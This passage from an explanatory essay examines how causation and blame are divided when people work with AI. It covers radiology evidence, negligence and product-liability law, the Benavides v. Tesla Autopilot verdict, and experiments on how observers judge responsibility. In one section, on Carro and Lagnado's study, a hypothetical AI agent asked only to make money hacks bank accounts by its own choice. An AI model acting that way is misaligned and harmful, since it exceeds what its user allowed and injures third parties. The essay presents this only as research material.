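| How often the AI's flags are right | Tests of the version in use, on this hospital's scanners |
| What the AI showed the doctor | A saved copy of its output, with the time and the threshold setting |
| What the doctor saw for herself | A log of the images she opened, and a reading she recorded before the flag appeared |
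| How good her readings usually are | Her earlier reports, compared with later diagnoses |
| How far she and the AI make the same mistakes | Past scans that both read separately |
| How bad each kind of error is | Guidelines written before the event |
| What else she could have done | Workload, staffing and the hospital's rules on second opinions |
| Whether a different decision would have helped | Later scans, pathology and evidence on how fast the tumour grew |

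Hospitals already keep some of these records. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues linked more than 100,000 scans to the AI's predictions, timestamps, the radiologists' reports and the patients' later scans. They could also tell how often a radiologist's cursor had hovered over the AI's alerts, though hovering is weak evidence of attention. Their records also distinguish the junior doctor who first interpreted a scan from the senior doctor who signed the report. If these are different people, there are two human contributions to reconstruct, but Douer and Meyer's formula includes only one.

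The hardest item to recover is what the doctor saw for herself. In Douer and Meyer's laboratory experiments this was the height of a rectangle, which the computer generated and could store, but a hospital's files contain no equivalent measurement. The nearest substitute is a first reading that the doctor records, with a rough level of confidence, before the AI's answer appears. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) uses this sequence of initial judgement, AI recommendation and final judgement to separate what people could do alone from what they did after seeing the AI's advice. Recording a first reading takes time, so a hospital might require it only for a sample of scans or for the most serious conditions.

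Most of the other figures come from statistics about other patients, so even a single-event measure depends on averages. The investigator has to decide which patients count as similar. If 20% of all patients sent for this scan have cancer, but 50% of those with this patient's symptoms do, using the narrower group raises the combined chance of cancer in the example from 8% to 26%. The doctor's decision still scores 1 with Douer and Meyer's payoffs, but it would not if a missed cancer were five times as bad as a needless biopsy. An honest investigator would report the result for each plausible set of figures and identify which figures change the verdict.

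## How legal liability uses causation and departs from it

An investigator can report a range of results, but a court hearing the patient's claim against the doctor has to decide for one side and, if the patient wins, set the damages. Both decisions depend on causation and on other rules, some of which make people pay for harm they did nothing to cause.

### A negligence claim, step by step

The patient would probably sue the doctor for negligence. The patient would have to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty.

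The analysis of legal liability starts with role responsibility. The doctor owes the patient a duty because she took on the job of reading the scan, while an uninvolved radiologist owes none.

To decide whether she breached the duty, a court compares her with a reasonable doctor who had the same information. Douer and Meyer's reasonability score makes a similar comparison using numbers. In England, a doctor is usually not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their reasons are logical. That could protect a wide range of behaviour while AI is new. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, radiologists differed so much in how often they accepted the AI's flags that a doctor at either extreme could find colleagues to support her.

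The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give evidence-based reasons for doing so, and that simply following it may fall below the standard of care. It also advised that a doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. This advice is sensible, but a hospital that requires notes only when doctors disagree with the AI will give busy doctors a reason to agree.

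Lawyers have similar duties. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a solicitor who had relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The judges said lawyers who use such research have a professional duty to check it, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. A lawyer can breach that duty even if the false citations don't change the result, whereas a negligence claim fails without harm.

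Courts usually apply the but-for test of causation to the breach, so a patient has to show that the harm would not have happened if the doctor had taken reasonable care. It is not enough to show that a different decision would have avoided the harm.

Courts sometimes decide causation by what the defendant should have done rather than what she would have done. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a hospital doctor negligently failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties. Only a tube in his airway would have prevented his cardiac arrest, and she said that she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The House of Lords held that the claimant could still win by showing that leaving out the tube would itself have been negligent, but he could not show this and the claim failed. Suppose our doctor never opened the file and insists that she would have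 cleared the patient anyway. Even if that is true, and her neglect made no difference to the outcome, a court could still hold her liable if no reasonable doctor would have cleared that scan.

The scope of the duty can also exclude harm that the breach caused. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), a doctor wrongly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with haemophilia and unrelated autism. With correct advice, she would have had tests during the pregnancy and ended it, so the doctor's mistake was a but-for cause of the costs of both conditions. The UK Supreme Court awarded her £1.4 million for the haemophilia rather than £9 million for both conditions, because the consultation had concerned only haemophilia. A supplier whose software looks only for blood clots would have a similar argument if the software gave no warning of a tumour in the same image.

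### Proof on the balance of probabilities

Claimants in civil cases have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. Florida's rule, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), requires evidence that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant. Prosecutors must meet a higher standard, proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

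If a claimant shows a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the loss, the court treats causation as certain and awards damages for the whole loss, but a claimant who shows only 45% gets nothing. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one, which delayed the patient's treatment by nine months and cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

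Some US states compensate patients for the lost chance itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), which concerned a missed stomach cancer, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award on this basis. The jury had valued the death at $875,000 and put the patient's chance of survival at the time of the negligence at 37.5%, so the award for the death was $328,125.

Different rules can give very different sums on the same facts. Suppose, as before, that an eight-month delay raises a patient's risk of death from 20% to 30%, so there is a one-in-three chance that it caused any given death. Suppose also that full damages would be £600,000. The family gets nothing for the death on the balance of probabilities. They would get £200,000 if damages were proportional to the probability of causation. The Massachusetts method subtracts the chance of survival after the negligence (70%) from the chance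 before it (80%) and awards that share of full damages, which is 10%, or £60,000.

All-or-nothing proof is a particular problem when many hospitals use the same software. If the only evidence is statistical, a claimant can show a more than 50% chance that the error caused the harm only if the error more than doubled the risk. A faulty update that raised deaths by half could kill hundreds of people, yet its supplier could win every case, which would give it little incentive to test updates.

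### What percentages of responsibility measure

When several people contributed to a loss, courts often express each person's responsibility as a percentage. Courts usually base these percentages on blame as well as causation. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law from the American Law Institute that judges often follow, lists two factors for setting them. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including what they knew and intended. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

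A 1945 statute lets British courts reduce a careless claimant's damages by whatever is "just and equitable". In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl in Scotland stepped out from behind a school minibus and was hit by a driver who had not slowed down. The trial judge held her 90% responsible, the first appeal court 70% and the UK Supreme Court 50%. Lord Reed explained that courts consider both blameworthiness and "causative potency". He added that the two faults could not be measured on the same scale, because the driver had failed in a duty to someone else, while the girl had failed to look after herself. The three courts reached different figures on the same facts, so such a figure should not be treated as a measurement.

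Florida's statute divides damages by "percentage of fault", and juries can assign a percentage to someone who isn't a defendant. In a product case, they may have to compare a driver's carelessness with a flaw in a car's design. The two have no common unit, and jurors don't have to explain how they chose the percentages.

The effect of the percentages also depends on local rules. Under pure comparative fault, a claimant who is 67% responsible recovers 33% of the loss. Most US states give nothing to a claimant who was mostly at fault. With several defendants, a court may make each pay only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, which is the general rule in England, the claimant can collect everything from one defendant, who must then pursue the others. This protects the claimant if one of them is bankrupt, but a minor contributor may have to pay for the whole loss.

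Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, proposes tying the payment more directly to causation. He observes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, usually holds a defendant either fully liable for a loss or not liable at all. He would make defendants liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss, because he sees tort law as a system of corrective justice, in which wrongdoers repair what they have done.

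The proposal is attractive when one hospital has to pay for a death to which a supplier and two other clinics also contributed. But it requires measuring degrees of contribution, and philosophers disagree about whether such degrees exist. Kaiserman also warns against treating responsibility as a fixed total, but the patient's loss is one, so a court would still have to convert his degrees into sums of money. And if one wrongdoer can't pay, the patient bears that part of the loss. It seems fairer to leave that risk with the other wrongdoers, at least when the patient did nothing wrong.

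### Paying without fault, or without having caused anything

Vicarious liability departs furthest from personal causation. To make the hospital pay as the doctor's employer, the patient only has to prove the negligence claim against the doctor. An AI system cannot commit a legal wrong, so no one can be vicariously liable for it. If software clears a patient by itself, the patient must show that a person or organisation was negligent, such as a manager who should not have enabled automatic clearance, or that the product was defective.

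Strict liability doesn't require proof of fault, but it usually still requires proof of causation. Under Florida's strict product liability law, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes it, a claimant must show that the manufacturer's product was defective or unreasonably dangerous and that this caused the injury. A design can fail either of two tests. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The second test comes close to requiring fault, because it concerns a choice the manufacturer could have made differently.

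### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

An injured person can find it very hard to prove how a defect in an AI system caused harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this easier and expressly counts software as a product. The claimant must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But the court must presume the causal link if the claimant proves that the product was defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For example, a patient who proved that scan-reading software had a flaw that made it miss small lung tumours, and that it had missed theirs, would not have to trace the error through the model.

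The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. It must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the tumour wasn't visible on the scan. Because the presumptions determine who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, a judgment that rests on one is weaker evidence of what happened than a judgment that rests on proof.

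If a defect and a third party's act or omission, such as a doctor's carelessness, both caused the damage, the supplier must still compensate the patient in full. The supplier can then try to recover some of the money from the hospital. Only the patient's own fault can reduce the payment.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions. For some years, then, two patients with identical injuries could face different burdens of proof because one hospital bought its system earlier.

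None of this helps a patient who sues the doctor for negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive with a presumption of causation for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. The revised directive also does little for the patient in the original case, where the AI correctly flagged the scan, because the patient would have to argue that the system's false alarms made it defective.

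### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest recent example of how much a payment can differ from a share of responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a set of features that steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 miles per hour, while the car continued to steer itself. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

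McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn him of them or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee admitted driving safely was his job. He also agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. But he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on Card Sound Road, which was neither.

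He also had a record of inattention. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

### Whether Autopilot was a cause

Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause. Nobody disputed that he would have avoided the crash if he had been watching the road. He had driven through that junction dozens of times, and each time the car had stopped because he braked. His hands were on the wheel and his foot was on the accelerator, so according to Tesla he was driving the car himself. Tesla also said that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

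The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, argued that Tesla's design contributed to the crash by making McGee complacent before he reached for the phone and then failing to warn him of what the car had detected. Moore said that an alert or braking at that point would have prevented the crash or greatly reduced the speed of impact. He also thought that Tesla could have prevented the crash by disabling automatic steering for a week after three lockouts or by restricting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

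The claim about complacency is harder to prove, because drivers dropped phones before Autopilot existed and some had run the same stop sign without it. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom still let the case go to a jury. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, that none of them has to be the main one, and that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out with certainty that McGee would have crashed without Autopilot.

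The argument about the missing warning is stronger. McGee told the police that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up, so a loud alert a few seconds earlier would quite likely have helped. Tesla's point about other cars in 2019 bears on whether the lack of an alert was a *defect*, since a court judges a design by what was feasible at the time. It doesn't bear on causation, because an alert could have saved Benavides Leon even if no manufacturer offered one.

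### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jurors did not have to specify which theory of causation they accepted, so the 33% can't be traced to the missing warning, the complacency or anything else. In its motion, Tesla describes the figure as its share of the fault, and elsewhere as showing that it played "at most a secondary causal role".

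The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, $20 million more than their lawyers had requested, and Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case* gives the amounts Tesla owed for each victim.

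| Award | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

So a company with a third of the responsibility has to pay nearly twice the whole loss. The other $86 million or so of the compensation was McGee's share, and how much of it the plaintiffs received depends on their settlement with him.

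Even without the punitive damages, the 33% alone would not have determined the payment. The plaintiffs could have collected all $129 million from Tesla under joint and several liability, or under the new EU directive if it had applied and a court had valued the losses equally. If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, he would have received nothing in most US states, as Marquette Law School points out. In Tempe, only Uber's safety driver faced a criminal penalty, but in Florida Tesla's money was at stake and the victims had good reason to pursue it.

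### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

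Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, because including one feature could expose them to claims for leaving out others. They also warn that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for no reason and cause other collisions. That is a fair objection to one of the plaintiffs' proposals, but a weak argument against locking out a driver who had ignored the warnings 23 times.

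Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, and notes that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But Tesla's share of responsibility does not show how badly it behaved. A company that knew about a danger and ignored it can deserve punishment even if it contributed less to a death than a careless driver did.

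Tesla's better argument is that its conduct was nowhere near bad enough for punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of wrongdoing comparable to manslaughter, and in 2025 a state appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, where Tesla says the evidence was materially identical. Tesla also complains that the jury heard prejudicial evidence about its handling of the crash data, which the judge later ruled irrelevant to punitive damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

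If the punitive award survives, the jury's finding that Tesla was 33% at fault could still reduce it. Tesla says that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to apply that cap. The dispute is over which compensation figure to multiply. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the award would stand. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share is about $128 million. Tesla argues that using the full figure would punish it for McGee's fault. But using the smaller figure would mean that Tesla is punished less for the same conduct when the driver is more careless. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts Tesla's calculation, the jury's finding about McGee will reduce what Tesla owes by another $72 million.

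## How observers assign causation and blame to people who used AI

The finding that McGee was 67% responsible for the crash was the jurors' opinion. Managers and accident investigators form similar opinions, which affect who pays damages, who loses their job and whose software a hospital stops buying. Psychologists have therefore studied how people judge events that a human and an AI both contributed to.

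Experimenters can change one detail of a story, keep the rest the same and see whether people's judgments change. Some details that affect those judgments have little to do with causation. But these experiments can't show who caused a real outcome. Even if nine people in ten held a doctor responsible for a late diagnosis, an earlier biopsy might still have missed the tumour.

### An AI agent that hacks bank accounts

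In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people in the UK and the US read short stories about an AI agent that steals money. In the first story, a user tells the AI to make money, and the AI hacks bank accounts without being told to. Fifty people rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2) and more to blame (78.4 against 45).

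A second experiment varied how much the human decided, with more than 50 people reading each version. When the user chose both the goal and the means, by telling the AI to hack banks to make money, the order reversed, and readers rated the user 82 for causation and the AI 62.2. When the AI chose both, the ratings were much the same as when it chose only the means. The ratings seem to have depended on who decided to commit the crime.

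The causation ratings reflected more than beliefs about but-for causation. Participants also estimated how likely the theft would have been without each contributor. When the user ordered the hacking, these estimates were about the same for the user and the AI, but participants rated the user 20 points higher for causation and 39 points higher for blame. They may have been using "cause" roughly as Hart and Honoré do, to mean a free and deliberate human act rather than anything the outcome depended on.

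Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. The table compares the average causation ratings for the same act.

| Act | Rating if a human did it | Rating if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering someone to hack banks | 82 | 56 |
| Carrying out that order | 84 | 62 |
| Asking only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Deciding to hack banks | 93 | 80 |

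The human scored higher than the AI for every act, although the act led to the same losses whichever of them did it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, since a human can refuse an order. That is a good reason to blame the human more, but not to think that the human contributed more to the theft.

In a fourth experiment, the story also mentioned the AI's developer, who had either released the system knowing that it could attack banks or skipped the security tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal. Mentioning the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

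The ratings also depended on how the story described the software. A fifth experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The causation rating of the user who had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25, though the user had done the same thing. Participants seem to have divided up something like a fixed total of causation, though nobody told them to, a mistake Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy. A defence lawyer could exploit this by describing the software in as many parts as possible.

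All these stories involve an AI agent that commits a crime, whereas the AI in the doctor's case only flagged a scan, and the flag was correct. People who rate an AI that steals as more of a cause than its user might not judge an AI that gives a doctor bad advice the same way.

### Whether a contributor could have changed the result

Experiments on teams suggest that people consider whether someone could have changed the outcome. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people play a game with three computer players. Each player counted the triangles in a picture. In different versions of the game, the team's result depended on the sum of the players' errors, the worst answer or the best answer. After each round, participants rated how responsible each player was for the result.

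Participants' ratings varied with the rule, as expected if people care about who could have changed the result. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which counts the other changes needed to make a player decisive, best fit the ratings of 52 of the 69 participants. Its median correlation with their ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.42 for a model based only on the size of each player's error and 0.46 for one based on the but-for test.

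In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) added a second factor. In their model, how responsible a person is rated depends on whether the person made a difference to the outcome (pivotality) and how important the person seemed to it before anyone acted (criticality). If this applies to hospitals, telling everyone that the doctor is the final safeguard could make her seem more responsible for a missed cancer, even if no doctor could have seen it.

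People can separate causation from blame. Lagnado and colleagues give the example of a siege in London where three police marksmen shot a man dead, and the inquest ruled that they had fired lawfully.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a task in which a human and an AI take turns driving a shared car to reach the human's workplace on time. The human knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where the traffic is bad, and neither knows about accidents until the car gets close. One of them starts driving, and at some point the AI asks whether to switch. The human then decides who drives the rest of the way.

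Fifty participants watched 16 of these commutes, all of which ended in failure, and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the human and the AI were. The model predicts the human's rating from two quantities. *E* is how likely the human was to make the other choice, given what they knew, and *S* is the probability that the other choice would have got them to work on time. The formula is

human's rating = a₁ + a₂E + a₃S + a₄ES,

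where the four *a*s are numbers fitted to the data. The predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings for the 16 commutes, compared with 0.38 for a model based only on how long the human had driven. For the AI the simpler model did better. How long the AI had driven had a correlation of 0.96 with its ratings, while a model based on what would have happened without its help reached 0.64. The AI's ratings varied little between commutes, however.

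Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The full model was the best fit for only three of the 50 participants, while time spent driving was the best fit for 21. A jury could easily include people who judge responsibility in each of these ways.

The 16 commutes formed eight pairs. Both commutes in a pair looked the same, except that in one of them the car would have arrived on time if the human had made the other choice. The human's choice was therefore a but-for cause of the failure only in that commute. Being a but-for cause raised the human's rating by an average of 6.5 points out of 100, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero.

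That is a small effect for what a lawyer would treat as the main causal question. Participants may have understood "responsible" to mean "at fault", which would give them good reason to ignore a difference the human could not have known about. An investigator who asks witnesses who was "responsible" may therefore learn very little about causation.

### Judging oneself and judging someone else

In an investigation, the person who used the machine and the people who judge them may see its contribution differently. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) tested this with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair did the harder version of the factory task from the ResQu experiments while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used both an accurate alert system and a less accurate one, and afterwards both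 students rated the first student's contribution on a seven-point scale.

| System | Worker's rating of own contribution | Observer's rating of worker's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Accurate | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Both workers and observers recognised that the worker contributed less with the accurate system, but the observers saw a smaller difference between the two systems. When asked which system the worker had relied on more, the workers leaned strongly towards the accurate one (6.2) and the observers only slightly (5.0).

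The two groups also explained errors differently. The weaker system was exactly as good as the workers at telling good items from bad, but the workers rated their own ability higher than the system's. Observers who saw the weaker system before the stronger one rated its ability 5.0, while the workers rated it 3.7. Douer and Meyer infer that the workers attributed the many errors mainly to the system, while these observers attributed them mainly to the worker.

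Douer and Meyer think that managers, who are further from the work, may have an even stronger bias, a concern the dairy study also raised. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the two groups' ratings were about the same overall. The observers may even have been more accurate than the workers about the better system, since the workers, like the students in the earlier experiments, overruled it too often.

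Douer and Meyer suggest regularly showing users and managers how accurate the person and the system each are. A hospital could do this cheaply, and it would be more useful if done before a cancer is missed rather than afterward.

### Mock jurors and doctors who overrule an AI

Several experiments have asked ordinary people to act as jurors in cases much like the doctor's. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. They read about a radiologist sued for missing either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some read nothing about AI, while others read different accounts of what an AI had found.

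Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises the same team's earlier work using the brain-bleed case. Mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the bleeding. They were also more lenient if they knew the AI's error rates, which are relevant to whether overruling it was reasonable.

A later experiment, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, is even closer to the doctor's case. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan, that the radiologist had found no bleeding, and that the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other read it first without the AI and then again with the flag.

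In both versions, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. Of those who read the single-reading version, 74.7% (106 of 142) decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) of those who read the version with two readings.

This isn't necessarily a bias, because reading a scan twice is some evidence of care. The experiment can't show whether the effect came from reading the scan twice or from doing the first reading before the AI's flag. Either way, recording a first reading before seeing the AI's answer might protect doctors in court as well as helping investigators.

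Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with an AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing at all. Patients then undergo extra scans and tests, which everyone pays for. The right to overrule the AI doesn't help a doctor who orders a biopsy only because she is afraid of a jury.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) looked at treatment instead of diagnosis. The participants were 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants learned that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so they rated only how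 reasonable the decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the US averages.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Within each row the dose and the harm are the same, and the AI's support raises the rating by 0.42. Giving the standard dose adds 0.29. So a doctor who gives a non-standard dose against the AI's advice gets the lowest rating, and one who gives the standard dose with the AI's support gets the highest. These effects are small compared with the differences between individual participants.

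The German physicians' ratings are particularly relevant because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. These physicians were more lenient than the US adults overall, but they too rated a doctor who accepted a standard recommendation higher (6.03) than one who rejected it (5.31). The German public gave less weight to the AI's support, especially when the dose was non-standard.

*Artificial intelligence in medicine and the negative outcome penalty paradox* (2025) warns that juries may punish doctors for bad outcomes whether they accept an AI's conclusion or overrule it. Both risks are real, but in these experiments agreeing with the AI usually made a doctor look better and never made her look clearly worse. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, which might weaken or strengthen the effect.

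### Why people sometimes blame the machine more and sometimes the human

Results differ even among experiments about driving. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that when the human and automated members of a driving team both made mistakes, people in one experiment blamed the automated one less, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more.

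Some of these results seem to conflict only because researchers made different comparisons. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compares a person working with an AI to a person working with another human. When something went morally wrong, people assigned more responsibility to the person whose partner was an AI. This is compatible with Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, where the AI scored higher than its user, because an AI can receive more blame than its user and still receive less than a human partner would have.

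Experiments on advice have found a similar pattern. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between an adviser and the decision-maker who followed the advice, on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was wholly responsible) to 100 (the adviser was wholly responsible). For selfish advice, the average was 37.8 when the adviser was human and 35.7 when it was an AI. Participants assigned most of the responsibility to the decision-maker in both cases, and very slightly more when the adviser was an AI.

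The setting matters partly because it determines who broke a rule. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and in the first two studies it made no difference whether that party was a human or a machine. This fits Carro and Lagnado's first story, in which the AI broke the law and the user did not. It doesn't fit their role-swapping experiment, in which a human scored higher than an AI for the same crime. People may treat an AI that follows orders as a tool, but this would explain only part of the difference, because the human also scored higher for deciding to hack the banks.

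Observers also tend to hold the human less responsible when the AI has more autonomy. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which the AI had a small, moderate or large part. The human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87 out of 7, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. The human had less authority when the AI had a larger part, so participants had good reason to change their ratings. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people held a supervisor more responsible for a supervised AI than for a completely autonomous one.

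However, people do not always excuse someone who had little control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* documents one example. The driver still looks like the person in charge, which is how someone becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

Observers' judgments also depend on whether they are asked about causation, responsibility, blame or punishment. In the experiment on selfish advice, people held the decision-maker slightly less responsible after human advice than after AI advice, but they did not punish the decision-maker any less. In Carro and Lagnado's study, when the user ordered the hacking, the gap between user and AI was almost twice as large for blame as for causation. A hospital that asks its staff about a missed cancer should therefore ask separately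 whether a biopsy would have found it, whether the doctor should have ordered one, and what should happen to the doctor now.
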